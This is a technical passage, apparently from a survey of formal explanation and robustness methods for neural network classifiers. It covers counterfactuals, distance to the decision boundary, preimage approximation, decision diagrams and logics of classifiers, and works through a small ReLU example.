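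Kolárik and colleagues observed the same effect on networks trained on heart-attack data, with one to four hidden layers. They compared fixing neurons with a less restrictive option, in which the solver keeps the full network but first tries the neuron states produced by the input. With the strong method, every explanation from the less restrictive option was contained in the corresponding explanation with all neurons fixed.

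However, explanations with all neurons fixed cannot extend beyond the linear region of the input. In the worked example, that region fills five sixths of the cube, but in a deep network it may be tiny. The comparison does not show how general these explanations are on deeper networks, because the original method provides no results to compare with there. A hybrid option leaves free the neurons whose state changes between the input and a nearby input of another class, so the explanation can extend into neighbouring linear regions towards the boundary.

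The experiments used networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons for images and up to eight hidden layers for medical data. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. Fixing all neurons was fastest on the medical data and on GTSRB, but it ran into time limits on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hybrid option was usually the fastest or second fastest. VeriX was much slower on images but slightly faster on the heart data. The formulas remain long, sometimes taking up megabytes when VeriX's take up kilobytes.

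### Slices and projections

Nobody can read such formulas, so users have to look at pictures or summaries. A picture of a 13-dimensional set can show only two or three features at a time. It can be either a slice, which keeps the other features at the input's values, or a projection, which includes a point if *some* values of the other features make the formula true.

For the formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, a slice and a projection onto x₁ and x₂ give different pictures. In the slice with x₃ = 3, the formula becomes x₁ ≥ 1, which covers three quarters of the square. The projection covers the whole square, because x₃ = 4 satisfies the formula for any x₁. It includes the point x₁ = 0, x₂ = 4, although the input (0, 4, 0) is in class 2, so the projection does not guarantee the class. On the heart data, the projections of "weaker" interpolants always filled the whole picture, although the explanations did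 not cover the whole feature space.

A slice does give a guarantee, but only for inputs that share all the other values. It can also be drawn next to the true decision boundary, which a program can estimate by running the network on a grid of points. For a box around the input, slices and projections are the same, so the problem arises only with more general shapes.

### Length, darkness and volume

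In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues propose three geometric summaries of convex explanations, the kind that the strong, mid and weak methods produce in the paper's experiments.

The first is the longest diameter, the longest straight segment inside the covered set. A program estimates it by picking random pairs of points on the surface and keeping the pair that is furthest apart. In one example with age and cholesterol, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the segment is

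0.3 ≤ age ≤ 1 and cholesterol = −0.096 × age + 0.24.

This short formula is itself an explanation, because a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Leopardi and colleagues interpret the formula as a linear relation between the features, unless the set is about equally long in all directions. But the longest segment can also reflect the shape of the feature space. In the worked example, three of the cube's four long diagonals lie in the class 1 region, and none of them resembles the rule 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂.

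The second summary is the minimum-norm point, the point of the covered set closest to the origin. For MNIST, where 0 means black, this is roughly the darkest image that the explanation covers. Leopardi and colleagues use it to identify pixels that must be brighter than 0, but a pixel that is brighter than 0 at this point can be 0 elsewhere in the covered set. For example, the minimum-norm point of the interpolant 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 5x₃ ≥ 17 is about (1.67, 0, 1.39), but the interpolant also covers (4, 0, 0), where x₃ is 0.

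They also found that strong interpolants give dense, recognizable digits while weak ones give sparse, fuzzy images, and they suggest that strong interpolants suit this task better. The weak interpolants' images may be fuzzy because they cover more inputs. In the worked example, the weak interpolant covers the origin, so its minimum-norm point is the origin itself, which corresponds to a black image. A more general explanation can therefore produce a less informative picture.

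The third summary is volume, which allows comparisons even when neither covered set contains the other. A program draws random points from the feature space and counts how many satisfy the formula. These are the average shares for the heart data:

| Interpolant | Share of the 13-dimensional space | Share of two-feature snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.00077% | 0% |
| Mid | 0.034% | 34% |
| Weak | 0.35% | 49% |

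Even weak interpolants thus cover only about 1/300 of the feature space on average. The share is this small partly because there are 13 features. A box that allowed each feature about 65 percent of its range would have the same volume, and one that allowed each about 40 percent would match the volume of strong interpolants. The share also weights all combinations of values equally, including ones that no patient has.

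Small volumes are hard to measure by sampling. With ten million points, the average error for mid interpolants was 1 percent, and the computation took 97 seconds. Leopardi and colleagues report similar errors for the other methods, but a region that fills 0.00077 percent of the sampled space would contain only about 77 of the ten million points, so the expected error is closer to 10 percent. If an explanation fixes even one real-valued feature, as some strong interpolants do, no random point will land in its covered set, and the estimate will be zero.

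## How far is an input from the boundary, and what would change its class?

A space explanation describes inputs that keep their class. Another question is how much a particular input has to change before its class changes. The answer is a distance and a point at that distance, which shows one way to change the class.

### Distance, radius and flip points

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The Euclidean norm is the change's ordinary length, and the maximum norm is the largest change in any single feature. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define an input's distance to the decision boundary as the smallest distance to an input of another class. An input of another class is called a counterfactual, so this is the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

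An input may have no nearest counterfactual. In the worked example, the boundary belongs to class 1, so class 2 has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary but no closest one. For this reason, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call the closest counterfactual ill-defined for continuous models. The distance can still be defined as an infimum, the greatest lower bound on the distances to all counterfactuals. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) define the robustness radius this way in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The definition in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) may not give a radius. It requires all inputs up to and including the radius to keep their class, and any larger radius to admit a counterexample. If ties in the worked example went to class 2, no number would meet both conditions.

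Another solution is to look for a point on the boundary itself. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) defines a flip point as an input where two classes have equal scores and every other class scores lower. A small step beyond it usually gives a counterfactual, except where two scores tie over a whole stretch of inputs.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) proves that the distance from an input to the nearest other class can be found without requiring that no third class scores higher at the tie. Suppose the input's class c ties with class i at a point where a third class scores higher. On the straight path from the input to that point, c must already have tied with another class, so a closer tie exists. The requirement does matter for the distance to one particular class, because two classes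 can tie inside the region of a third. For example, with the scores x, −x and 1, the first two classes tie at x = 0, where the third scores higher.

### One point, two uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would see no relevant difference, although the network gives it another class. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have to be different for the network to give another class. Both can come from the same optimization problem:

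minimize ‖x′ − x‖ subject to κ(x′) ≠ κ(x).

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary present flip points as a way to measure how far an input is from the boundary and to find what would change its class. In a bond court, a judge could use them to learn which changes in an arrested person's features would turn a recommendation to release into one to detain. Someone with bad intentions could also use them to exploit the network's flaws, or add them to the training data with wrong labels.

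The formula is the same for both uses, but an attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while a loan applicant needs one they can make. A counterfactual gives the features to change and their new values, whereas a contrastive explanation lists only the features.

### The distance from (1, 1, 3)

At (1, 1, 3), the quantity 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ is 17, and it must fall to zero to reach the boundary. If the features could be any real numbers, the shortest path to the boundary plane would be perpendicular to it, with Euclidean length 17/√(6² + 4² + 5²) = 17/√77 ≈ 1.94. But this path ends at about (−0.32, 1.88, 1.90), where x₁ is negative.

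Inside the cube, x₁ can fall only to 0, which lowers the quantity by 6. The other two features must lower it by the remaining 11, which takes a distance of 11/√41, so the total distance is √(1 + 121/41) ≈ 1.99. In the maximum norm, x₁ again lowers the quantity by 6, and moving both x₂ and x₃ by d lowers it by 9d, so the distance is 11/9 ≈ 1.22, the value at which the empty set stopped being an abductive explanation.

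| Norm | Distance without the domain | Distance in the cube | Nearest boundary point in the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1.94 | 1.99 | (0, 2.07, 1.66) |
| Maximum | 1.13 | 1.22 | (0, 2.22, 1.78) |
| Sum of the changes | 3 | 3.2 | (0, 1, 0.8) |

The choice of norm affects both the distance to the boundary and the suggested change to the input. The nearest point has a higher x₂ under the first two norms, but x₂ stays at 1 under the sum of the changes.

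### Searching for a near counterfactual

Any counterfactual gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, since the nearest one can't be farther away. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a method that searches for a counterfactual by local linearization. Let f be the predicted class's lead over a rival and w the gradient of f at the current point. If f were linear, the shortest step to the boundary would be −f·w/‖w‖². DeepFool takes this step towards the rival that appears closest, recomputes f and w, and repeats until the class changes. On two ImageNet classifiers, the resulting changes averaged 0.27 and 0.19 percent of the image's Euclidean norm, less than a tenth of what an earlier one-step method needed.

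Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the minimum. In the worked example, h₂ is inactive at (1, 1, 3), so the lead is proportional to 2x₁ + x₃ and the first step doesn't change x₂. That step ends at (−1, 1, 2), outside the cube. If we move the result of each step back to the nearest point of the cube, the search approaches (0, 1.01, 0.81), at a distance of 2.41. This is 21 percent more than the minimum, because x₂ starts to change only once h₂ becomes active.

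*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives two ways to recognize a poor result. A minimal Euclidean change ends on the boundary, not past it, and meets it at a right angle. The right-angle test is valid only away from the edge of the feature space, so the true nearest point in the cube, (0, 2.07, 1.66), would fail it.

Some studies skip the search and use the first linear estimate, f/‖w‖, as the distance. On their network for ships and planes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that this estimate was too low by a factor of about 2 for images very near the boundary and by a factor of 20 or more for some others. In the worked example the estimate is √5 ≈ 2.24, which is too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Searching along the estimated direction until the class changed gave a much better estimate, on average 1.06 times the flip-point distance. But for 7 percent of the images, the line left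 the set of valid images before the class changed. The same happens to the line from (1, 1, 3), which leaves the cube at (0, 1, 2.5) while still in class 1.

Flip-point methods use an optimizer to search for the closest point on the boundary, subject to limits on each feature. The problem is not convex, so the optimizer may return a point that is only locally closest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried several optimization packages, which nearly always agreed. For one image they found a flip point at a distance of 0.178. A common type of attack, which searches within a distance of 0.5 for whatever most strongly favours the wrong class, returned an input at 0.494. Treating that as the distance to the boundary would have overstated the network's robustness for that image almost threefold.

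### Exact distances and lower bounds

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a failed search for a nearby input with a different class does not prove that the network is robust. Safety claims therefore need a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, meaning a distance within which the class provably stays the same.

Mixed-integer programming can find the exact distance. The solver uses the network's constraints from the verification problem, but minimizes the distance instead of a score. If it stops early, it still gives a lower bound on the distance, and any counterfactual found so far gives an upper bound. Marro and Lombardi used this method to measure how closely ordinary attacks approximate the exact distance, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the maximum norm, the closest result from a pool of seven simple attacks overestimated the distance by an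 average of 4.1 percent for MNIST and 2.2 percent for CIFAR-10. The error was below one grey level for 80 percent of the MNIST images and 98 percent of the CIFAR-10 images.

These gaps are small, but the networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and were at best 56 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. The averages also omit the 12 to 16 percent of cases in which the solver did not prove its answer optimal, and the attacks could have done worse on those. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours. A faster version of the attacks was nearly as accurate and took eight hours on one desktop computer.

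Marro and Lombardi suggest running such attacks on each new input and flagging the input if an attack finds another class within ε. Every flagged input is certainly within ε of the boundary, but an unflagged input may be too.

A verifier can also close in on the distance from both sides. For (1, 1, 3) in the maximum norm, a binary search between 0 and 4 goes as follows:

| Radius tested | Result | Distance is now between |
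|---|---|---|
| 2 | counterexample (0, 3, 1) | 0 and 2 |
| 1 | proved | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | counterexample (0, 2.5, 1.5) | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | counterexample (0, 2.25, 1.75) | 1 and 1.25 |
| 1.125 | proved | 1.125 and 1.25 |

Elsaleh and colleagues speed this up by reusing the combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has already ruled out, since these remain impossible within any smaller radius. On an MNIST network, this cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds. The search still reached a precision of 0.001 within the time limit for only 185 of 1,000 images, compared with 160 without reuse.

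Some lower bounds on the distance take less computation to find. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main approaches: formal verification, randomized smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote) and networks with a known Lipschitz constant. We can derive a Lipschitz bound for the worked example from the last hidden layer. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) points out that the scores are linear in that layer's outputs, so finding the closest flip point there is a convex problem that can be solved reliably and exactly. At (1, 1, 3) the hidden outputs are (5, 0), and the boundary is the line h₁ = 4h₂, at a distance of 5/√17 ≈ 1.21. The hidden layer stretches distances between inputs by a factor of at most 2.68, so the input must move by at least 1.21/2.68 ≈ 0.45 to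 reach the boundary.

The methods give these Euclidean results for the same input:

| Method | Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First linear estimate | 2.24 | nothing |
| DeepFool, kept inside the cube | 2.41 | the distance from above |
| Closest flip point | 1.99 | the distance from above; exact if the optimizer finds the global minimum |
| Mixed-integer search | 1.99 | exact once it finishes |
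| Lipschitz bound | 0.45 | the distance from below |

### Counterfactuals after the model changes

A small change to the network's weights can return a counterfactual just past the boundary to its original class. The input (0, 2.08, 1.65) is in class 2, but if retraining lowered the weight of h₂ in both scores from 4 to 3.8, the input would return to class 1, and an applicant who had followed the advice would be rejected again.

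One remedy is to require the counterfactual to be valid for every network whose weights lie within a given range. If the weight of h₂ may be anything from 3.5 to 4.5, the worst case is 3.5, and the point must satisfy 5.5x₁ + 4.5x₃ < 3.5x₂. The distance from (1, 1, 3) rises only from 1.99 to 2.02. A related guarantee covers people who cannot match the recommended values exactly, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that provide it by returning a whole region of counterfactuals. Allowing an error of 0.1 in every feature raises the distance to 2.19.

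Real retraining changes all the weights at once, and often by a lot. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested what happens to counterfactuals under eight kinds of change, including new training data, new random starting weights, other architectures and small random changes to the weights. They trained five small networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. The table gives the average share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, and their average distance in units of each feature's typical spread:

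| Method | Breast cancer: valid | Distance | Home-equity loans: valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, with no protection | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS, with a probabilistic guarantee for random weight changes | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbour, with no protection | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RNCE, with a guarantee for all small weight changes | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
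| RobX, strict setting, with no formal guarantee | 100% | 2.62 | 100% | 1.37 |

The formal guarantees were poor predictors of whether counterfactuals would survive retraining. On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of the APΔS counterfactuals survived small weight changes, but only 11 percent survived retraining from a new random initialization. The guarantee doesn't cover retraining of this kind, so the result doesn't contradict it. Small weight changes altered 0.95 percent of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled dataset altered 4.9 percent. RNCE did well under retraining too, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, not to the certificate.

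RobX moves a candidate towards a training example around which the network's predictions are stable. It was the most reliable method and required the largest changes, but reliability depends on more than distance. On the loan data, the nearest-neighbour method required nearly as much change as RNCE, but 16 percentage points fewer of its counterfactuals survived. The benchmark covers only numeric tables and networks with two layers of 32 neurons.

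*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) offers probabilistic guarantees instead. Its method accepts a counterfactual only if the predicted probability of the new class is high and varies little across plausible models. The guarantee depends on whether those models resemble the one the lender will use next.

### Does the nearest point mean anything to a person?

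The nearest image that a network classifies differently usually looks identical to the original, so it does not help explain why the original was given its class. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest boundary point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes were still not noticeable at the fiftieth direction. For a network trained on adversarial examples, whose boundary was further away and flatter, they became noticeable at about the twentieth. The distances found by the search are upper bounds, so the true nearest points are at least as close.

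This is a good objection to using the nearest point as an explanation, but not to using it as a measure of vulnerability, where invisible changes are the concern. Researchers who want explanations have mostly responded by changing the optimization problem.

Karimi and colleagues require boundary points to resemble real data, partly because a network learns its boundary from such data and random boundary points have little practical interest. They generate candidates with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and then search between them for boundary points. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) combines a model of the data distribution with the average prediction of many plausible classifiers, and the user sets the minimum average probability for the desired class. Both methods use a learned model to define what counts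 as realistic, without proof that the definition is right.

The other change is to make the norm reflect how hard each change is for the person. In the worked example, suppose a unit change in x₃ is four times as hard as one in x₁ or x₂. The boundary point that is easiest to reach then moves from (0, 1, 0.8), which leaves x₂ unchanged, to (0, 3.75, 3), which leaves x₃ unchanged. If x₁ is a feature nobody can change at will, such as age, the nearest point in Euclidean distance is (1, 2.66, 0.93), and the distance rises from 1.99 to 2.65. The network doesn't determine how hard each change is, and two applicants with identical records may need different advice. But ruling out some changes never brings the boundary closer, so a certified lower bound for the unrestricted problem remains valid as long as the norm stays the same.

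## Can a whole class region be written down?

Most of the explanations so far start from one input. A global explanation describes a whole class region, ideally with a classification rule such as 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂ for class 2 of the worked example. Every ReLU network has such a rule for each class, but the rule may be too long to read or take too long to compute.

### Exact rules and their length

Each linear region of a ReLU network contributes at most one polyhedron to a class region. Joining the descriptions of these polyhedra with "or" gives an exact rule, but often a needlessly long one. For example, the earlier network with ten features predicts class 2 when at least one feature is above 0.9. Its ten neurons create 1,024 linear regions, and class 2 fills all but one of them, so the rule lists 1,023 polyhedra, even though ten inequalities joined by "or" describe the same set.

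Exact computation is slow even for tiny networks. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on a network that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. The network has two features and 20 hidden neurons. Each lot is a square, so four inequalities describe it, but the network's class regions needed between 7 and 20 polytopes (bounded polyhedra), and each region took more than 50 minutes to compute. For a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, the averages were 131 polytopes and 106 minutes.

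### One polytope inside the region and one outside

Preimage approximation replaces the exact class region with two simpler sets: an inner approximation that lies inside the region and an outer approximation that contains it. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) focused on inner approximations, and the later PREMAP computes both.

The method uses linear bounds like those of the CROWN family. For class c, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the difference between c's score and each other class's score. Wherever all the lower bounds are positive, the network predicts c, so these inequalities and the limits of the domain define an inner polytope. Wherever any upper bound is negative, the network does not predict c, so the remaining inputs form an outer polytope.

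In the worked example, an input is in class 2 when s₂ = −h₁ + 4h₂ is positive. Since h₁ is always 2x₁ + x₃, only h₂ needs bounds. ReLU(z) is never below αz for any α between 0 and 1, which gives

s₂ ≥ −2x₁ − x₃ + 4α(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The inner approximation depends heavily on α:

| α | Inner approximation of class 2 | Share of the cube | Share of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 4x₁ + 3x₃ < 2x₂ | 5.6% | 62.5% |
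| 1 | 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂ | 8.9% | 100% |

PREMAP therefore adjusts α to make the polytope as large as possible. It estimates the volume by drawing random inputs and counting how many satisfy the inequalities. A count changes in jumps, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth function that it can maximize by following the gradient.

For the outer approximation, the earlier bound h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ − x₃ + 8)/3 gives 10x₁ + 7x₃ < 4x₂ + 32. This region covers 64.5 percent of the cube, more than seven times the volume of class 2. The bound has no α to adjust.

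### Refinement by splitting

To improve a loose approximation, PREMAP divides the feature space and computes new bounds for each part. It always splits the part where the approximation and the class region seem to differ most in volume. As in branch and bound, it can split on the range of a feature or on the state of a ReLU. Here is the effect of one split on the outer approximation of class 2:

| Split | Share of the cube covered |
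|---|---|
| none | 64.5% |
| halve x₂ | 48.0% |
| halve x₃ | 47.0% |
| halve x₁ | 45.3% |
| h₂ active or inactive | 8.9% (exact) |

Splitting on h₂ gives the exact region because s₂ is linear in both parts. In deeper layers, the surface where a neuron switches is usually bent, and PREMAP cuts along a flat approximation of it.

The result is a union of polytopes that don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. A user can stop the program at any time and still have a valid approximation. The program proves only that a polytope lies inside the region or that a union contains it. The share of volume is estimated from samples, so *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) added confidence intervals in a new version, PREMAP2. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

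### How far the approximations reach

Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the exact region, so it is at most 1 for an inner approximation and at least 1 for an outer one. These are results from Zhang and colleagues for networks with few features, using splits on features:

| Task | Approximation | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | inner | 4 | 0.95 | 1.1 s |
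| | outer | 4 | 1.08 | 1.1 s |
| Collision avoidance (average) | inner | 15 | 0.91 | 10.8 s |
| | outer | 1 | 1.04 | 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, 128 hidden neurons | inner | 66 | 0.76 | 31 s |
| | outer | 22 | 1.25 | 11 s |
| Dubins rejoin, a control task, 512 hidden neurons | inner | 677 | 0.75 | 590 s |
| | outer | 43 | 1.24 | 42 s |

The approximation is far faster to compute than the exact region, though it leaves out a small part of it. But a list of 677 polytopes is no easier for a person to read than the network, so approximations of this size are mainly useful to other programs.

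PREMAP2 chooses which neurons to split by how much error their linear bounds cause, and it draws new samples when a part of the region has too few left. Björklund and colleagues compared it with the original PREMAP on control tasks, letting both programs split on ReLUs for up to ten minutes. For a lunar lander, PREMAP2 covered 75 percent of the region in 30 seconds, while the original reached 49 percent in ten minutes. For Dubins rejoin, PREMAP2 covered 47 percent after about ten minutes and the original covered 0 percent. This comparison understates the original, which had covered 75 percent of the Dubins rejoin region for the same range of inputs in about three minutes by splitting on features, though on a different computer. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that splitting on features may suit some of these tasks better.

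PREMAP2 has a clearer advantage over the original on images. In one experiment, a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in a 32 × 32 photograph of a traffic sign could take any colours, while the other pixels stayed fixed. The goal was to cover 90 percent of the patches that leave the class unchanged. For a fully connected network, PREMAP2 succeeded within ten minutes in 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the original. For a convolutional network, the rates were 70 and 36 percent. Few patches changed the class, so the set of all patches was often already a good outer approximation.

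These image experiments describe only a tiny part of a class region, since at most 36 of the 1,024 pixels can vary. Zhang and colleagues let every pixel of an MNIST image vary, but only slightly. Covering 75 percent of the correctly classified images took 40 polytopes when each pixel could change by 0.07 and 563 when it could change by 0.09. Neither approach comes close to describing every image that a network would classify as a "7".

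### What a user can conclude

An inner approximation gives conditions that are enough for a class, while an outer approximation gives conditions that are necessary for it:

| Approximation of class c | Input it covers | Input it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | certainly in class c | could be in any class |
| Outer | could be in any class | certainly not in class c |

An inner approximation is therefore a space explanation of class c. With two classes, the inputs outside an outer approximation of c form a space explanation of the other class. For example, a loan classifier approves every applicant who meets the conditions of the inner approximation of "approved" and rejects every applicant who doesn't meet those of the outer approximation.

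In the worked example, the input (1, 1, 3) is in class 1, but the first outer approximation of class 2 also covers it, since 10 + 21 is less than 4 + 32. After a split on x₁, the condition for inputs with x₁ ≤ 2 becomes 18x₁ + 13x₃ < 8x₂ + 48. The input fails this condition because 57 is greater than 56, which proves that it is not in class 2.

Anyone with a particular input can run the network on it, so the approximations are more useful for statements about many inputs at once. Björklund and colleagues examined a network with two features and an extra class for outliers, which are inputs unlike the training data. An outer approximation of the "not an outlier" region can only certify that inputs are outliers. Adding an inner approximation makes it possible to certify that inputs are normal as well. Computing both approximations took about ten seconds in total.

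An inner approximation can also help when a verifier is inconclusive. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN could not decide whether an MNIST image kept its class when each pixel changed by up to 0.04. PREMAP found two polytopes that together contained every image sampled from this set of perturbed images. This proves the class for every image in the polytopes, but not for the whole set.

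The two approximations together also bound how often a class occurs. Björklund and colleagues studied a small network that predicts high incomes, using an assumed distribution of people. The outer approximation showed that the network predicts a high income for at most 53.2 percent of women, and the inner one showed that it does so for at least 66.9 percent of men. Apart from sampling error, the gap is therefore at least 13.7 percentage points. They conclude that the network violates their fairness threshold, but that threshold is a difference of 0.15, or 15 percentage points, which this lower bound does not reach.

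### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

If every feature has only two values, it is sometimes feasible to describe a class region exactly, even with hundreds of features. A decision diagram is a graph in which each node tests one feature and the answer determines the next node, until the path ends at a class. In an ordered diagram, all paths test the features in the same order, and paths that continue identically share their remaining nodes.

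The diagram for the dolphin classifier, which has one three-valued feature, needs only three nodes (gills, teeth and length), while the full table has 24 rows. The diagram also makes it easy to count dolphins by working backwards from the last node, because the work grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of rows in the table. At the length node, 2/3 of the values lead to "dolphin". Half the animals that reach the teeth node have many teeth and are dolphins, and the other half go on to the length node, so the share of dolphins at the teeth node is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. Half of all animals have gills and are not dolphins, so the overall share is 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12, or 10 of the 24 rows.

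A diagram can be small even when the list of explanations is very long. The earlier classifier that requires at least ten "yes" values among 20 features can have 184,756 abductive explanations for one decision. A diagram of it needs only 110 nodes, because each node represents only the numbers of "yes" and "no" values read so far.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled networks whose features are 0 or 1 and whose neurons output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so each neuron is a logical function of its inputs. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 requires A or B if C is 0, and both if C is 1. They compiled each neuron separately and combined the results into a sentential decision diagram, which is more general than an ordered binary decision diagram and can be exponentially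 smaller.

One of their networks distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, with 98.7 percent accuracy. Its diagram had 5,900 nodes and gave exactly the same class as the network for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images. Using the diagram, they found that three white pixels in one image of a zero were enough to guarantee that the network would classify it as a zero. They then filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

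Diagrams also make it possible to answer questions that a verifier cannot resolve with one search for a counterexample, such as how many pixel flips it takes on average to change an image's class. Shi and colleagues compared two networks that distinguish ones from twos with 98.2 and 96.9 percent accuracy. Over all possible images, the average was 11.8 flips for the first network and 3.6 for the second. The difference was much smaller on the test images of real digits, where the averages were 4.5 and 2.6.

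The main obstacle is the size of the diagrams. Compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard, and with n inputs its diagram may need about 2^(n/2) nodes. Rounding the weights helps. One neuron with 256 inputs, which distinguished zeros from ones, was still 98.6 percent accurate with two digits of precision in its weights, while all ten attempts to compile it with five digits ran out of memory. However, the diagram describes the rounded neuron, which can classify some inputs differently from the original. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), which proposes a competing method, criticizes several earlier methods for handling only small networks.

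Compilation is easier if all weights and inputs are +1 or −1. Each product in a neuron's sum is then +1 if the weight and input agree and −1 if they differ. With n inputs and bias b, the sum is at least zero exactly when at least (n − b)/2 inputs agree with their weights. This is a counting condition like "at least ten out of 20", so each neuron has a small diagram. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this to build one diagram per class for networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. An earlier method that learned the diagram from queries handled about five hidden neurons and 64 inputs. But for the larger networks, the new diagrams cover only images within a limited number of pixel flips of a given image, so they do not describe whole class regions either.

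### A logic for statements about classifiers

A logic of classifiers can express claims about both single decisions and whole class regions. Liu and Lorini model a classifier with yes-or-no features as a set S of inputs and a function f that gives each input a class. S may omit impossible combinations of features, such as being male and pregnant. Their main operator is [X], where X is a set of features. The formula [X]φ is true at an input if φ is true at every input in S with the same values for the features in X.

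For Alice's loan application, [{gender, ownership}] "rejected" is true, so these two features are enough to settle the decision. [{employment}] "rejected" is false, because a man with a job would get the loan. If X is empty, the operator covers all inputs, which makes it possible to state a classification rule:

[∅] (accepted ↔ employed and (male or owner)).

Liu and Lorini also study how hard it is to decide whether some classifier makes a given formula true. The problem takes polynomial time for a fixed, finite set of features but is NEXPTIME-complete if the number of features is unlimited, which makes it much harder than NP-complete problems are thought to be. Even with a fixed set of features, the constant factor in the running time can be huge. With two classes, there are 65,536 possible classifiers on all combinations of four features and more than four billion on those of five.

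### Classifiers that are only partly known

All the methods above require access to the network, which the people affected by its decisions rarely have. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) replaces the single function f with a set of possible classifiers. A person knows a statement if it is true for every classifier in the set.

Their example is a program that accepts or rejects conference papers based on whether they are significant, original, clear and anonymous. Someone submitting a paper knows only that the program accepts papers with all four qualities, rejects papers that are not anonymous, and never changes an acceptance to a rejection when a quality is added. Of the 65,536 possible classifiers, 19 fit this description.

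These 19 classifiers give an inner and an outer approximation of the "accepted" region. The inner approximation contains only the combination with all four qualities, which all 19 accept. The outer approximation contains the eight anonymous combinations, each of which at least one classifier accepts. All 19 reject the other eight. The author therefore knows the decision for nine of the 16 combinations and cannot predict the other seven.

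Suppose the program accepts a paper that is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. If it accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, the abductive explanation is {original, anonymous}. If it accepts anonymous papers that are significant, the explanation is {significant, anonymous}. Fixing all three qualities guarantees acceptance in both cases, but that set isn't minimal in either. The actual classifier has an abductive explanation, but the author cannot identify one because no set of features is an abductive explanation under every possible classifier.

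If the author learns that the program accepts every original, anonymous paper, only six possible classifiers remain. Five of them have {original, anonymous} as an abductive explanation of the decision. The sixth accepts every anonymous paper, so its only explanation is {anonymous}. The author therefore still doesn't know whether originality is necessary.

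## Do proofs over all possible inputs suit real data and real users?

A proof over the full feature space covers every input, including ones that could never occur. In the worked example, x₃ = 3 alone does not guarantee the decision on (1, 1, 3), because there are counterexamples such as (0, 4, 3). If no real input resembles (0, 4, 3), the explanation includes a second feature only to rule out inputs that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes abductive explanations longer than necessary. It also makes contrastive explanations doubtful, since the change of class may require an impossible input.

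Researchers have responded in two main ways. Some tell the verifier which inputs are impossible, while others accept counterexamples if they are improbable enough.

### Adding known constraints

A constraint is a formula that every real input satisfies, such as "only women can be pregnant". Adding it to the formula ψ makes the verifier search only for counterexamples that satisfy the constraint. Suppose that x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ always holds in the worked example. Then h₂ is always inactive and every input that satisfies the constraint is in class 1, so no feature needs to be fixed.

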